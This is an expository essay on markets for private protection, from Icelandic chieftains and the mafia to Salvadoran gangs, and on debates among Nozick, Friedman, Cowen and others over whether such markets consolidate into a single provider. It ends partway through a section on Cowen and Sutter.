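# Historical markets for private protection and whether they consolidated

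## What a protection market is and how to tell whether it has consolidated

Protection is a service that guards a client against theft, violence or cheating, or enforces the client's claims against other people. Its supplier relies either on force or on a collective refusal to deal with offenders. In most countries today, people get most of their protection from police and courts and pay for it through taxes. Where no government could supply protection, or where people did not trust their government, they turned to chieftains, mafia families, clan militias and associations of merchants. A protector is any person or organisation that supplies protection, whether clients pay freely or under threat. A protection market is a setting where two or more protectors operate and no state holds an effective monopoly of force.

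Some of these markets kept many protectors for centuries, and others ended with a few or only one. A market consolidates when protection passes into fewer independent hands, by purchase, merger, agreement or conquest. Social scientists have argued for decades about when to expect this. In *Production, Trade and Governance* (2025), the criminologist Federico Varese traces the modern study of the subject to the economic historian Frederic Lane, who wrote in 1958 about governments as sellers of protection. The subject is of interest partly because consolidation may be how states first formed.

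### An odd service

Unlike the value of bread, the value of protection "depends upon how strong the others are", as the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) pointed out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. A farmer protected by ten armed men is fairly safe if his neighbour's protector has five, but in trouble if that protector has fifty. So when one protector grows, its rivals' service loses value even if they haven't changed it.

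Protection is also unusual because anyone strong enough to guard a warehouse is strong enough to rob it. In *Proprietary Public Finance*, the economist Stergios Skaperdas (2011) gives the example of the security firm Brinks. Its customers do not fear its guards because they can sue the firm, and the courts and police of a modern state would back the lawsuit. Without those institutions, customers would need another way to enforce their contract with the guards. The only remaining restraint Skaperdas mentions is social norms. He mentions them in passing, but they could matter a good deal in a society where everyone knows everyone's relatives.

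Cost also favours a single protector in each neighbourhood, even before anyone has conquered anyone. *The political economy of organized crime* (Skaperdas, 2001) observes that someone who already guards one house can guard the house next door for much less. According to the sociologist Charles Tilly's *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), Lane had gone further and thought that competition in producing violence generally raises costs. Unlike rival bakers, who have to bake more cheaply, rival armed bands each have to hire and feed more men.

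### Telling protection from extortion

United States law, as quoted in Savona and Zanella's chapter on organised crime in Europe, defines extortion as obtaining property from someone whose consent comes from the wrongful use of force, violence or fear. When studying protectors, it also helps to know whose violence the client fears. Tilly used this to distinguish racketeers, who create a danger and then charge to keep it away, from legitimate protectors, who guard people against a danger they do little to control.

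This gives a workable test. A payment is for protection if the client would still make it after this particular protector's own threat disappeared, and it is extortion otherwise. Often the client would still pay, but less, so a single payment can be partly both. Suppose a shopkeeper pays a local strongman ten coins a week but would willingly pay six to anyone who kept burglars away. Six of the coins then buy protection and the other four are extortion.

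Real cases are messier. *Mafia*, by the sociologist Diego Gambetta (2000), retells a complaint, recorded in 1863, from a Neapolitan coachman who had bought a hopeless horse that slipped on slopes and bolted at the sound of bells. He blamed the sale on the absence of his protector, a member of the Camorra (the Naples counterpart of the mafia), who used to oversee the horse market and take a tip from both buyer and seller but was now in jail. The coachman missed him and called him a great gentleman. By the test this is protection, because the coachman wanted to go on paying even after jail had removed any threat the man posed.

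But the same gentleman had helped him the year before to pass off a blind horse as a sound one. Gambetta thinks such a protector gains from some cheating in the market, because it shows everyone what happens to people who do without him. This makes the test hard to apply, because while we can imagine the market without the protector's threats, it is much harder to imagine how the rest of it would work if he had never been involved. The Tuscan landowner Leopoldo Franchetti, who investigated Sicily in 1876 and on whom Gambetta draws heavily, thought it was usually impossible to distinguish avoiding a harm from gaining a benefit.

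A payment can also pass the test and still do harm. Gambetta and Reuter found that the most common service racketeers sold to legitimate industries was enforcing agreements between firms to divide up the business. The firms wanted this service and paid for it, but it harmed their customers and any competitor left out of the agreement.

Historical events occasionally come close to this test. *Shaping mafia power through extortion*, a recent article on protection money in Italy, describes growing numbers of merchants who report the demands and refuse to pay, as the mafia groups' ability to impose them has weakened. This suggests that a fair part of the money had been extortion. The evidence is imperfect, though, because the merchants were now working with the authorities and so had another protector.

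For these reasons it is safer to use "protector" as a neutral word and to examine the mixture case by case. Varese also cautions that people may want protection and not get it, or get it without wanting it, and this applies to every market of this kind.

### Four outcomes and their signs

A protection market is plural when it has several independent protectors, none of whom can command the others. A plural market can take three forms, and the alternative to all three is a single provider. Four signs help tell them apart.

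| Outcome | Independent protectors | Share of the largest | Can clients switch without moving? | Can newcomers enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition | Several in the same place | Well short of the whole | Yes | Yes |
| Cartel | Several, with an agreement on territories, prices or newcomers | Varies, and tends to stay put | Seldom on better terms | Only against the members' joint resistance |
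| Local monopolies | One in each district, several overall | All of its own district, part of the whole | No | Only by taking a district |
| Single provider | One | All, or nearly all | No | No |

The column on switching matters most, because a market with many protectors can look competitive even when no client can choose between them. This was the case in El Salvador in the 2010s. *Market Structure and Extortion* (Brown, Montero and colleagues, 2024) uses the records of a large wholesale distributor whose lorry drivers made more than 50,000 payments to gangs there between 2012 and 2019. Most of the country's gang members belonged to MS-13 or Barrio 18, which were bitter rivals. The two gangs competed for territory, and a driver paid whichever one held the street where he was delivering. The distributor could therefore never get better terms from one gang by threatening to switch to the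 other.

In March 2016 the two gangs announced a pact to respect each other's boundaries and have a coordinating committee of twelve deal with disputes. The national homicide rate fell by nearly half. Brown and colleagues compared municipalities where both gangs had been active with those where one gang already operated more or less alone, which the pact should not have affected. The amounts paid rose by 20 to 25 percent in the formerly contested municipalities relative to the others. They argue that the gangs could now shift effort from fighting to collecting. Arrests for gang threats also increased after the pact, which is consistent with this explanation.

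Before March 2016, El Salvador had local monopolies with violently disputed borders, and afterwards it had a cartel. Counting protectors would not have revealed the change, because there were still two gangs and no driver had gained or lost a choice. Rivalry had kept payments down because fighting used up the gangs' resources, not because payers had any choice. That kind of competition is bad to live under, and the fall in killings is a large benefit to weigh against the higher payments.

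Counting has another weakness, which is that it treats a giant and a dwarf alike. Economists who want one number for how concentrated a market is mostly use the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares of all suppliers:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here each s is one supplier's share of the market, written as a fraction. H is close to 0 when there are many tiny suppliers and equals 1 when there is only one. If the market has n suppliers of equal size, H is 1/n.

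In an invented valley of 100 farms, four chieftains protect 40, 30, 20 and 10 farms. The index is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, a little above the 0.25 that four equal shares would give. If the largest chieftain buys out the one with 20 farms, the shares become 60, 30 and 10 percent, and the index rises to 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Because squaring gives large shares extra weight, a purchase by the largest chieftain raises the index more than the same purchase by the smallest would.

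The index depends heavily on where we draw the market's boundary. If each of the original four chieftains has his own corner of the valley and tolerates no rival there, the index for the valley is still 0.30, but for any one farmer it is 1. The index also depends on what the shares measure. Brown and colleagues had no good map of gang territory, so they used each gang's share of the killings the two gangs had committed in a municipality over the three years before the pact, and checked the result against the home districts of jailed gang members. This is sensible, but it measures who was fighting, so a gang that holds a place quietly will look smaller than it is. Historians of medieval societies seldom have data this good, and have to work from the number of chieftaincies or families and from who held them.

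### The usual end point

A fully consolidated protection market is usually a state. Max Weber, the German sociologist, gave the standard definition of a state in a Munich lecture published in 1919. Hurst's (2019) abridged translation, in *Classical Sociological Theory and Foundations of American Sociology*, defines a state as a community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in a particular territory. Weber added that other people and institutions may use force only as far as the state permits. Hired guards at a bank therefore do not break the monopoly, since they work with the state's permission.

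A warlord who has beaten every rival in a province is a single provider, but he is a state in Weber's sense only if people accept his claim to be the one source of legitimate force. Skaperdas remarks that no state has ever held an absolute monopoly on force, which is why the definition of a protection market uses the term *effective* monopoly.

In Europe the process was slow. Tilly describes how the Tudor kings and queens of England broke up the great lords' private armed bands and razed their fortresses, and how Cardinal Richelieu began the same work in France in the 1620s. The French crown's monopoly took about another half-century to become real. Rulers did much of this by force, but they also bought rivals off with, among other things, tax exemptions and honorific offices. Most European monarchs did not command forces that far exceeded any others in their own territories until the later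 eighteenth century. Varese puts mafias and states in the same category, with the difference that states are not illegal.

### Four cases and three views

Iceland had no king and no common executive from about 930, when its general assembly first met, until the Icelanders submitted to the Norwegian crown in 1262–64. A farmer attached himself to a goði (plural goðar), a chieftain who represented and protected him in return for his support.

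Merchant guilds were associations of traders from one town or region, and they flourished in Europe from roughly the eleventh century to the sixteenth. Rulers of foreign trading towns protected visiting merchants, and the guilds protected their members against those rulers, mainly by threatening to take the members' trade elsewhere.

An official report of 1838 already described the Sicilian mafia as an established force, according to Gambetta, and mafia families still exist in Sicily. They have protected landowners, traders, politicians and smugglers, often against dangers the families themselves created.

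Somalia's central government collapsed in January 1991, and for many years no successor controlled the country. Clan militias, guards hired by businessmen, and elders who applied xeer (the customary law between clans) protected people to very different degrees.

Writers on anarchy and the state often return to these places because they have few other cases to argue from. States now claim nearly all the land on earth, and most societies that lived without one left few records. Defenders of stateless order tend to cite Iceland, and some cite Somalia, while their opponents cite the mafia. *Sicilian Mafia* (Gambetta 1993) analyses the mafia as an industry that sells private protection. A reviewer in Mises Daily, a libertarian outlet, praised the book but disputed the likeness between mafiosi and the private defence agencies that some libertarians hope for. None of the four is a pure case. Sicily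 had an Italian state, though a weak one, for most of the period, and the guilds dealt with princes who had armies.

There are three views of how such markets develop. Nozick argued that self-interest alone would bring nearly everyone in a territory under one dominant protective agency, which would be a state in most respects. The economists Murray Rothbard and David Friedman argued that competing agencies could last without any of them becoming a state. An essay at Libertarianism.org on *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* contrasts Rothbard's version of this position with Nozick's. Skaperdas and the economist Kai Konrad expect several armed protectors to survive side by side, each taking wealth from the people under it and spending the gains on holding off the others.

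## The view that one provider absorbs the rest

Nozick wanted to show that people who looked after their own safety would end up with something like a government without planning to found one. He compared this to the way money can arise from barter. Traders prefer to accept goods that are easy to trade again, so they settle on a few such goods without anyone proposing a currency.

### From neighbours to agencies

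*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* starts with people who have no government and enforce their own rights. It takes its account of the problems they face from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. People who judge their own quarrels overestimate the harm they have suffered and punish too harshly. The other side retaliates, and neither side can convince the other that the feud is over. Someone wronged by a stronger neighbour may get no redress.

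In Nozick's account, neighbours agree to defend each other. Everyone is then always on call, and one paranoid or quarrelsome member can call out the whole group. The problems get worse when two members fall out and each asks the rest for help. If the group stays out, factions may form and break it up. A policy of staying out would also attract aggressors, who could join every group in the area so that none would act against them. Nozick therefore expected nearly all the groups that survived to have some procedure for deciding such disputes, and most people to prefer groups that tried to find out who was in the right.

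Division of labour frees neighbours from having to be on call to protect one another. Entrepreneurs hire people to work as guards, and an agency selling a range of policies at different prices replaces the group of neighbours. The agency does not want to be drawn into fights by clients who take private revenge, so it refuses to protect them from the consequences of revenge it did not approve. Individuals therefore give up much of their own use of force before any two agencies clash.

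In *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, Smith, Skarbek and Wilson (2012) tested protective groups in a laboratory by comparing participants who could form groups and pool their resources with participants who could not. Allowing groups did not increase cooperation and may have made conflict worse. The evidence is modest because laboratory players have few of the ties of kinship and reputation that hold real groups together. It counts more against the claim that groups end feuding than against the prediction that a single provider wins, since that prediction allows for some fighting.

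### When two agencies disagree

In Nozick's account, several agencies at first sell protection in the same area. Eventually a client of one accuses a client of another, and the agencies reach different verdicts, so one sets out to punish a man the other has promised to defend. He thought only three outcomes were worth considering.

One agency may keep winning its conflicts with a rival. The rival's clients are then badly protected in any quarrel with the winner's clients, so they switch to the winner.

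Alternatively, each agency may win fights near its own base and lose those near the other's. Clients who live in the rival agency's area either move or switch agencies, until each agency has a district to itself. Nozick expected about as much conflict at the border between the districts as at a border between states.

The two agencies may also be evenly matched. After some costly battles, or to avoid them, they agree to send cases they disagree on to a third judge, or they settle in advance which of them handles which cases. Nozick called the result "one unified federal judicial system", with the agencies as its components.

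Repeated victory by one side is the only one of these outcomes that produces a single provider. Home advantage produces local monopolies. A common court leaves several agencies operating in the same place, and clients can apparently still switch between them. Nozick predicted either something much like a minimal state (one that only protects people and enforces their contracts) or a group of such states, each with its own territory. The popular version of his argument, in which one firm absorbs all the others, goes further than he did.

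Nozick also had to explain why clients would not settle for the second-best protector the way they settle for a second-best baker. He argued that protection is worth less when other people have stronger protectors, and that the weaker agency's service gets worse with each client it loses.

If a farmer is equally likely to quarrel with each of his 99 neighbours, and ten of them use the strongest agency, he will face that agency in about one quarrel out of ten. Once eighty of them use it, he will face it in about eight out of ten. His own agency then fails him most of the time, even if it has not lost a single guard. When he leaves too, its remaining clients have even more reason to follow. Nozick called this a "declining spiral".

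The spiral happens only if clients can tell which agency is strongest and are free to join it. The lorry drivers who paid gangs in El Salvador knew which gangs were strong, but they could not choose whom to pay.

### What an advantage in force is worth

How quickly one agency pulls ahead depends partly on how reliably the stronger side wins. Economists often describe this with a formula that the economist Gordon Tullock introduced for contests such as lobbying. If two sides have forces A and B, the chance that the side with force A wins is

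p = Aᵐ / (Aᵐ + Bᵐ)

The exponent m is decisiveness, or how much a small advantage in force raises the chance of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, called it the "mass effect parameter" and worked out its effects. Equal forces have equal chances whatever m is. When m is 1 or less, each extra fighter raises the chance of winning by less than the one before. When m is above 1, each extra fighter adds more than the one before until the force reaches some fraction of its rival's size, about 58 percent at m = 2, and adds less after that. As m grows without limit, the larger force becomes certain to win.

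With forces of 60 and 40, the stronger side wins 60 percent of the time at m = 1, about 69 percent at m = 2 and about 84 percent at m = 4.

But one battle does not consolidate a market. To see the effect of Nozick's spiral, suppose that after each battle, clients whose fees pay for 10 units of force leave the loser for the winner, and that the two agencies keep fighting until one has all 100 units. The results follow from this invented rule and the formula.

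| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that the larger agency wins the first battle | Chance that it ends with everything | Average number of battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 75% | 7.9 |
| 2 | 69% | 83% | 5.6 |
| 4 | 84% | 92% | 4.5 |

When clients follow the winner, a modest advantage becomes a large one. One of the two agencies eventually gets all the clients however decisive battles are (at any value of m), even if each battle is close to a coin toss, because an agency that has lost its last client cannot come back and no newcomer can enter. Decisiveness affects only which agency wins and how soon. The prediction of a single provider may therefore depend less on weapons than on whether clients actually leave losers and whether new protectors can set up.

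Hirshleifer (1995) later asked in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* when armed rivals can coexist if there are no clients to win over. He defined anarchy as any setting where rivals can take resources and hold them by force, with no authority over them. Each rival divides its effort between producing things and fighting over them. He concluded that anarchy lasts only if decisiveness, the degree to which greater fighting effort brings greater success, is low enough and incomes stay above the minimum that participants need to survive.

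If a slightly larger force takes nearly everything, each side must match the other's spending on arms, and one may be unable to keep up. A participant whose income falls below the minimum also drops out, even though no one has beaten it decisively.

When anarchy breaks down, the result may be a hierarchy such as a state, which is roughly what Nozick expected, or it may be what Hirshleifer called "amorphy", in which nobody holds resources long enough to defend them. Hirshleifer (2009), in a book chapter also titled *Anarchy and its breakdown*, gives the example of fish in the open sea, which eat on the move and do not defend territories.

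Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, puts Hirshleifer's threshold at some value of decisiveness above one. But when he treated each side as a group of individuals, he found that fighting and production can coexist even at high decisiveness, though the balance gradually becomes easier to upset. This is because every member gains from the group's victory whether or not he fought, so each is tempted to leave the fighting to others. The result probably applies better to a clan or a village militia than to an agency that pays its guards wages.

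Another of Hirshleifer's results is harder to reconcile with Nozick's argument, since it suggests that an early lead in wealth need not grow. Caruso's *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict* sets out the model. Two sides split their resources between production and arms, then divide their combined output in proportion to their arms (m = 1). If one side starts with 60 units and the other with 40, each does best by putting 25 into arms. The richer side then produces 35 and the poorer side 15, and because their arms are equal, they share the total of 50 equally.

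The poorer side has put over 60 percent of its resources into fighting and the richer side only about 40 percent. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The two sides end up with equal incomes as long as one has no more than three times the other's resources. Beyond that, the poorer side puts everything into fighting and still ends up with less, but the gap in income is smaller than the gap in resources.

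Nozick could reply that these two sides have no clients who might leave. A protector that spends over 60 percent of its resources on fighting has to charge its clients a lot or give them little in return, and many of them will leave if they can.

The formula may exaggerate the pressure to fight. Hirshleifer (1989) pointed out that it rules out stable peace, because if neither side is armed, the first to field even a tiny force takes everything. He thought it fitted idealised battlefields, where both sides have full information and the terrain is the same everywhere. For places with refuges, poor information and tired victors, he proposed a version in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two forces, not the ratio. An unarmed side then keeps something, and if the mass effect is low enough, neither side gains by arming first. Refuges, poor information and exhausted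 fighters were common where people bought private protection, so the second version may often be the better guide.

### How European rulers removed their rivals

Tilly's history of Europe has much the same outcome as Nozick's story, but clients' choices play almost no part in it. Tilly listed four things that states do with organised violence. They fight rivals outside their territory ("war making"), remove rivals inside it ("state making"), protect their clients against the clients' enemies, and collect the means to pay for all this.

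These activities reinforce one another. A king who wanted to beat a neighbouring king needed money and men, so he built up tax offices and courts to get them. Once no local lord had an army to resist collection, he could tax more and fight a bigger war. A king who did not do this risked losing to one who did. The Tudors' and Richelieu's campaigns against the great lords were part of this process.

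In an earlier book Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in the Europe of 1500 and about 25 in the Europe of 1900. This is the best evidence that protectors can consolidate on a very large scale. It gives less support to Nozick's mechanism, because the winner of a war took over the loser's peasants along with the land, and the peasants did not choose a better protector for themselves. Consolidation also stopped well short of a single provider. Europe in 1900 was a set of local monopolies, most of them far larger than those of 1500.

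Home advantage, one of Nozick's outcomes, helps to explain why conquest might stop. Suppose again that two agencies have forces of 60 and 40, but that the larger one can use only 30 at the smaller one's base, because the other half must guard the road and carry supplies. The smaller agency wins 57 percent of battles at its own base if m = 1, and 76 percent if m = 4. High decisiveness, which favoured the larger agency on neutral ground, therefore protects the smaller one at home. The strongest protector in a region may not be the strongest in every part of it.

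Home advantage protected hundreds of small rulers in 1500, but by Tilly's figures most of them had lost their independence by 1900. A protector that takes over the nearest district gets a base closer to the next one. So distance may only delay consolidation, and the length of the delay depends on roads, ships and the cost of keeping an army in the field.

### Whether a common court makes one agency

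Nozick counted protection agencies that share a court as a single system. The libertarian writer Roy Childs thought this was a cheat. He quipped that we might as well say all the farmers in the world together have a monopoly on food production. The philosopher Jared Warren (2026), who reports the quip in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, agrees with Childs and calls Nozick's usage an abuse of language.

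The best reply is that a federation of agencies, unlike the world's farmers, gives each client one final judge. A client who loses before that judge can no longer count on his own agency to resist the verdict, which for him is much like living under one government.

But this describes the client's position, and whether the market has consolidated depends on the agencies' position. Suppose an agency refuses to comply with a court ruling against it. If the court has its own force and can compel the agency, the agencies have become branches of one provider. If the other agencies have to decide whether to act together, they are still independent protectors, and their peace lasts only as long as they prefer it to fighting. Nozick did not say which kind of court his agencies would set up. Childs seems to be right about courts that rely on the agencies for enforcement. Even then, agencies can use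 a common court to meet and agree on prices or exclude newcomers, a danger that critics of competing agencies have emphasized.

Rothbard objected to the battles that precede the court in Nozick's account. In an essay that Mises Daily republished, he argued that it was absurd to expect agencies on a free market to fight, because fighting would drive clients away and cost too much. He also thought battles contradicted Nozick's assumption that every agency acts in good faith, since at least one side in any battle must be an aggressor.

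The point about good faith is weak, because two honest agencies can reach different verdicts from the same evidence, and each will then believe the other is the aggressor. The point about cost is better, but Nozick partly allowed for it, since his evenly matched agencies may go to a common judge without fighting. The likely result of a battle can also affect the terms of a settlement, because an agency that expects to lose has reason to accept worse ones.

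Dowd (1997), in *Anarchy, Warfare, and Social Order*, made a similar point about cost against Hirshleifer, who had assumed that nobody could enforce a peaceful settlement without a superior authority. Dowd answered that people could enforce it themselves, by making each party post a bond in advance or by refusing to deal with anyone who ignored a ruling. In one of his examples, from the courts that medieval merchants ran for themselves, a fish wholesaler named John of Homing had sold herring that turned out to be mixed with sticklebacks and rotten fish. He made up the loss because he wanted to go on selling fish and the other merchants would otherwise have stopped trading with him. Dowd conceded that such mild penalties would hardly have restrained the gunslingers of the American West, though he thought private agencies there had also learned that fighting was expensive.

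Rogers, Smith and Wilson's *Violence, Access, and Competition in the Market for Protection* reports a laboratory experiment in which some participants played "elites" who could use violence and others played "peasants" who produced wealth. The elites fought each other far more when they had greater access to the peasants. When access was limited, they fought less but took markedly more tribute. Competition for clients seems to have caused battles in this experiment, whereas Rothbard expected the wish to keep clients to prevent them. However, fighting in a laboratory costs participants only part of their earnings.

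### From what could happen to what would happen

Warren's most useful contribution is to distinguish, at each step of Nozick's argument, between what *could* happen and what *would* happen. He grants that a dominant agency could emerge but denies that it would, and thinks stalemates and stable markets are more likely. He quotes Rothbard, who in 1977 accused Nozick of deciding by pure reasoning what a free market would do, despite contrary evidence from history and existing institutions. Rothbard thought a dominant agency in a particular area was conceivable but "not very likely".

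Warren also doubts Nozick's earlier assumption that one agency would do the detective work, the judging and the punishing because these functions tend to come together. He finds it more plausible that specialised firms would sell them separately or in bundles, as private security firms and insurers do now. If he is right, a guard firm could lose a battle without putting the judges out of business, and the spiral towards a single provider would be weaker. But today's security firms can specialise because police and courts back them up. Without police, a judge who cannot enforce a ruling needs an ally who can, and that ally gains power over the judge.

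Another reply to Warren is that he considers only what would happen if nobody violated anyone's rights, because he is judging an argument about justification. Historical protectors burned farms, took hostages and killed rivals, which gave the stronger side more ways to win than Nozick allowed it. Someone could therefore accept everything Warren writes about peaceful markets and still expect violent ones to consolidate. Warren's "not very likely" is also a forecast, and he supports it with no more calculation than Nozick did.

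Nozick did not claim that actual states had arisen in this way. He thought the account would be worth having even if none had, because we would learn something by finding out why events took another course. That is a reasonable defence of a thought experiment, but it makes the prediction hard to refute, since any market that keeps several protectors can be treated as a case to explain rather than as evidence against it. The prediction is easier to test if it is limited to markets where clients can leave a losing protector, the winner's force can reach those clients, and new protectors seldom appear.

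## The view that competing providers can last

In *The Machinery of Freedom*, first published in 1973 and revised in 1989, David Friedman argued that clients would leave an agency that fought battles even if it won them, whereas Nozick thought losing would drive clients away. Other economists have debated Friedman's argument ever since.

### Friedman's case

In Friedman's example, a man comes home to find his television missing. His protection agency, Tannahelp, has a camera in the living room that recorded Joe Bock carrying the set out. Bock denies taking it. Tannahelp threatens to send six large employees to collect the set, and Bock replies that his own agency, Dawn Defense, has promised to protect him from people who break into his house.

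Dawn could send eight men to meet the six, but a fight would be expensive whoever won. Guards who risk injury want higher wages, the agencies would have to raise their fees to pay them, and a new firm called Murbard is waiting to undercut them both. So they take the case to an arbitrator. If the arbitrator clears Bock, Tannahelp compensates Bock and Dawn for their trouble. If he finds Bock guilty, Dawn steps aside, because it never promised to help Bock keep a stolen television.

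Friedman expected established agencies to make these arrangements in advance. Each pair would sign a contract naming the court for their disputes, and agencies whose clients wanted different laws would bargain. Suppose one agency's clients would pay an extra $20,000 a year for courts that impose the death penalty, and another's would pay $40,000 to avoid such courts. The second agency pays the first $30,000 to accept a court without the death penalty, and raises its own fees by $35,000. The first agency cuts its fees by $25,000. Each agency gains $5,000, and both sets of clients are better off.

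In this account, agencies behave well because their clients can leave. Friedman imagined a world where everyone lives in a house trailer and speaks the same language. If a French president announced conscription in that world, everyone would have left France by the next morning. Clients of a private agency could change protectors without even moving. An agency that settles its disputes in battle "has already lost, however many battles it wins", because people do not like paying for gunfights outside their homes.

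Friedman and Nozick could both be right about clients, who dislike both weak protectors and expensive wars. Which dislike matters more depends on how long a defeated rival keeps giving way. If one short fight persuades a rival to give way in the next hundred disputes, the winner's clients get good value for their fees and Nozick's spiral begins. If every dispute needs a new fight, the winner's fees keep rising and its clients gradually leave.

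Friedman took more seriously the danger that the agencies would combine and set themselves up as a government. He thought this might be practical if two or three agencies covered the whole United States, but not if there were 10,000, and he guessed that the number would be "nearer 10,000 than 3". Judging by the performance of existing police forces, he thought an agency with a million clients would be far too big to be efficient. The book puts the country's population at 200 million, so 10,000 agencies would average 20,000 clients each, and even if each agency had a million clients, there would be 200 of them.

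This is the weakest step in Friedman's argument. American police forces do not have to defeat each other, and the best size for catching burglars may be much smaller than the best size for winning a war. The best size for catching burglars is the relevant one if agencies would seldom fight, but Friedman cannot assume they would seldom fight, because that is part of what he had to show.

He accepted that a takeover was possible even with many providers, and wrote that ultimately only an armed population could prevent one. But he pointed out that soldiers and police already hold most of a country's weapons and usually do not seize power, mainly because they believe it would be wrong or would not work. He also thought that people who rose by pleasing customers would be less inclined to attempt it than people who rose through politics or the army.

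### Cowen's objection

In the story of the television, Tannahelp and Dawn keep their fees down and avoid fighting partly because a newcomer such as Murbard could take their clients. The argument therefore depends in part on newcomers being able to enter the market. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *Law as a Public Good* (1992) that the established agencies could keep them out.

Cowen classed protection as a network industry, meaning one in which a firm has to cooperate with its competitors to have anything to sell. Banking is another example, because each bank has to honour the others' cheques, whereas supermarkets can ignore their rivals. He included protection because an agency that cannot settle disputes peacefully with its rivals would repeatedly have to fight them, and so would have little to offer clients.

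The economist Bryan Caplan explained why this matters in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"* (1993). Ordinary cartels tend to break down because members secretly cut their prices, newcomers undercut them, or some firm refuses to join. A network of protection agencies can expel price-cutters and holdouts and refuse to admit newcomers. An expelled agency may have to close, whereas a supermarket expelled from a cartel can go on selling bread. Once the agencies act together, they also have nearly all the weapons. Caplan noted that the members would still have difficulty dividing the profits, as in ordinary cartels, because large firms usually want to keep the existing shares and small ones want to grow.

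Cowen concluded that defenders of competing agencies faced a dilemma. If the agencies cannot cooperate, they will fight. If they can cooperate well enough to suppress outlaws, they can also suppress competitors and then tax everyone. Caplan quotes him: "If punishing potential competitors is too costly, punishing outlaws is too costly."

### The exchange of 1994

Friedman replied to Cowen in *Law as a Private Good* (1994). He agreed that agencies would need relations with each other but denied that this made them a network of Cowen's kind, according to Powell and Stringham's survey of the debate, *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy* (2009). A set of contracts between pairs of agencies is very different from one contract for the whole industry. Grocery shops' contracts with their many suppliers do not help the shops fix prices. If agencies deal only in pairs, there is no industry-wide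 group that could expel a member.

However, if each pair of agencies needs its own contract, the number of contracts grows quickly. For n agencies it is n(n − 1)/2, so 20 agencies need 190 contracts and 10,000 need almost 50 million. Friedman himself expected many agencies to use the same courts for convenience, and a court that everyone uses begins to resemble a club. Caplan replied that most crime is local, so 20 agencies in Los Angeles would have many disputes with each other and hardly any with agencies in Boston. He predicted 10 to 30 loose networks, linked by contracts between pairs of them. This makes a single national cartel less likely, but 20 agencies in one city could still form a local one.

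In his *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy* (1994), Cowen said much the same about Friedman's 10,000 agencies. He noted that the United States already has a very large number of police forces, which work together, and argued that the important number is how many independent bodies can make a final decision. In his view, many small agencies would produce many small governments, more like the Swiss confederacy than a united Europe, and some of these would merge over time. The comparison with police forces is weak evidence, because they cooperate under laws and courts that a state provides. But the point about final decisions holds wherever a common court can compel the agencies that use it.

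Friedman and Cowen also disagreed about agencies that refused arbitration. Friedman thought such an agency would lose its customers without anyone organising against it. Cowen doubted this, because an agency that promised never to hand over a guilty client might do very good business. He thought it would fail only because the other agencies would attack it or cut it off, and that they could do the same to an agency that charged too little.

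This argument seems to skip a step. Agencies can resist an outlaw agency without a common plan because each has clients whom the outlaw's clients rob. None has a similar reason of its own to attack a cheap competitor.

### Why a court might hold when a cartel does not

Caplan and the economist Edward Stringham based their answer to Cowen on this difference. In *Networks, law, and the paradox of cooperation* (2003), they argued that Cowen had failed to distinguish self-enforcing agreements, which each party keeps because breaking them would leave that party worse off, from agreements that are not self-enforcing. Caplan had earlier made the point using boycotts. Nobody has to force a shopkeeper to stop dealing with a known thief, but somebody may well have to force him to stop dealing with an honest wholesaler whose prices are low.

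Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, makes the difference clearer. Suppose two agencies, Able and Baker, have a dispute, and each can go to arbitration or fight. The numbers below are invented yearly profits, with Able's first in each pair.

| | Baker arbitrates | Baker fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Able arbitrates** | 10, 10 | 1, 6 |
| **Able fights** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

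If Able expects Baker to arbitrate, it earns 10 by arbitrating and only 6 by fighting, so it arbitrates. The same is true of Baker. Economists call this a coordination game, because each side does best by matching the other. Once both agencies expect arbitration, neither wants to depart from it, and nobody has to punish anyone. But fighting can also last, because if Able expects Baker to fight, it earns 2 by fighting and only 1 by offering to arbitrate. The table therefore shows that peace can last, but it doesn't show that the agencies will reach it.

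Now suppose that Able and Baker are at peace and agree to charge a high price.

| | Baker keeps the high price | Baker undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| **Able keeps the high price** | 15, 15 | 4, 18 |
| **Able undercuts** | 18, 4 | 10, 10 |

Able earns more by undercutting, whether Baker keeps to the agreed price (18 instead of 15) or undercuts too (10 instead of 4). The same is true of Baker, so both undercut and each earns 10, when each could have earned 15 by keeping to the agreed price. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game where each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. If arbitration is like the first game and price-fixing is like this one, agencies could keep the peace and still fail to form a cartel, and Cowen's dilemma disappears.

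The argument is weaker when the agencies compete year after year. Undercutting gains Able 3 this year, but if Baker then cuts its own price for good, Able loses 5 in every later year. A patient agency would keep the high price if it expected its rival to notice a cut. A rival is quite likely to notice when there are two agencies but not when there are two hundred, so Friedman's guess about the number of agencies still matters.

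Caplan and Stringham looked for evidence in American banking before the antitrust laws. Banks formed clearinghouses, associations that settled payments between members. A clearinghouse tested applicants, inspected members' books, fined those who broke its rules and could expel them. These were the powers that worried Cowen, but Powell and Stringham report that clearinghouses tried and failed to fix interest rates. Caplan and Stringham also describe the Suffolk Bank of Boston, which ran a club for clearing banknotes and, according to some members, treated them high-handedly. Unhappy members helped found a rival, the Bank of Mutual Redemption, and many of the Suffolk's clients switched to it in 1858.

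The banking cases are useful because antitrust law cannot explain the result. Caplan had admitted in 1993 that antitrust law might explain why the banks that issue Visa cards still compete. But a protection network could close a rival by force, which the Suffolk Bank could not do.

### Refusing to arbitrate with newcomers

Cowen and the economist Daniel Sutter replied in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy* (2005). They accepted that price-fixing takes more organisation than arbitration, but denied that arbitration is as simple as the coordination game makes it look. In their version of a dispute, an agency does best when it stands firm and the other gives way, and worst when both stand firm. If disputes are repeated, each agency has a reason to fight early on to show that it will not back down, and an agency that always gives way loses its clients.

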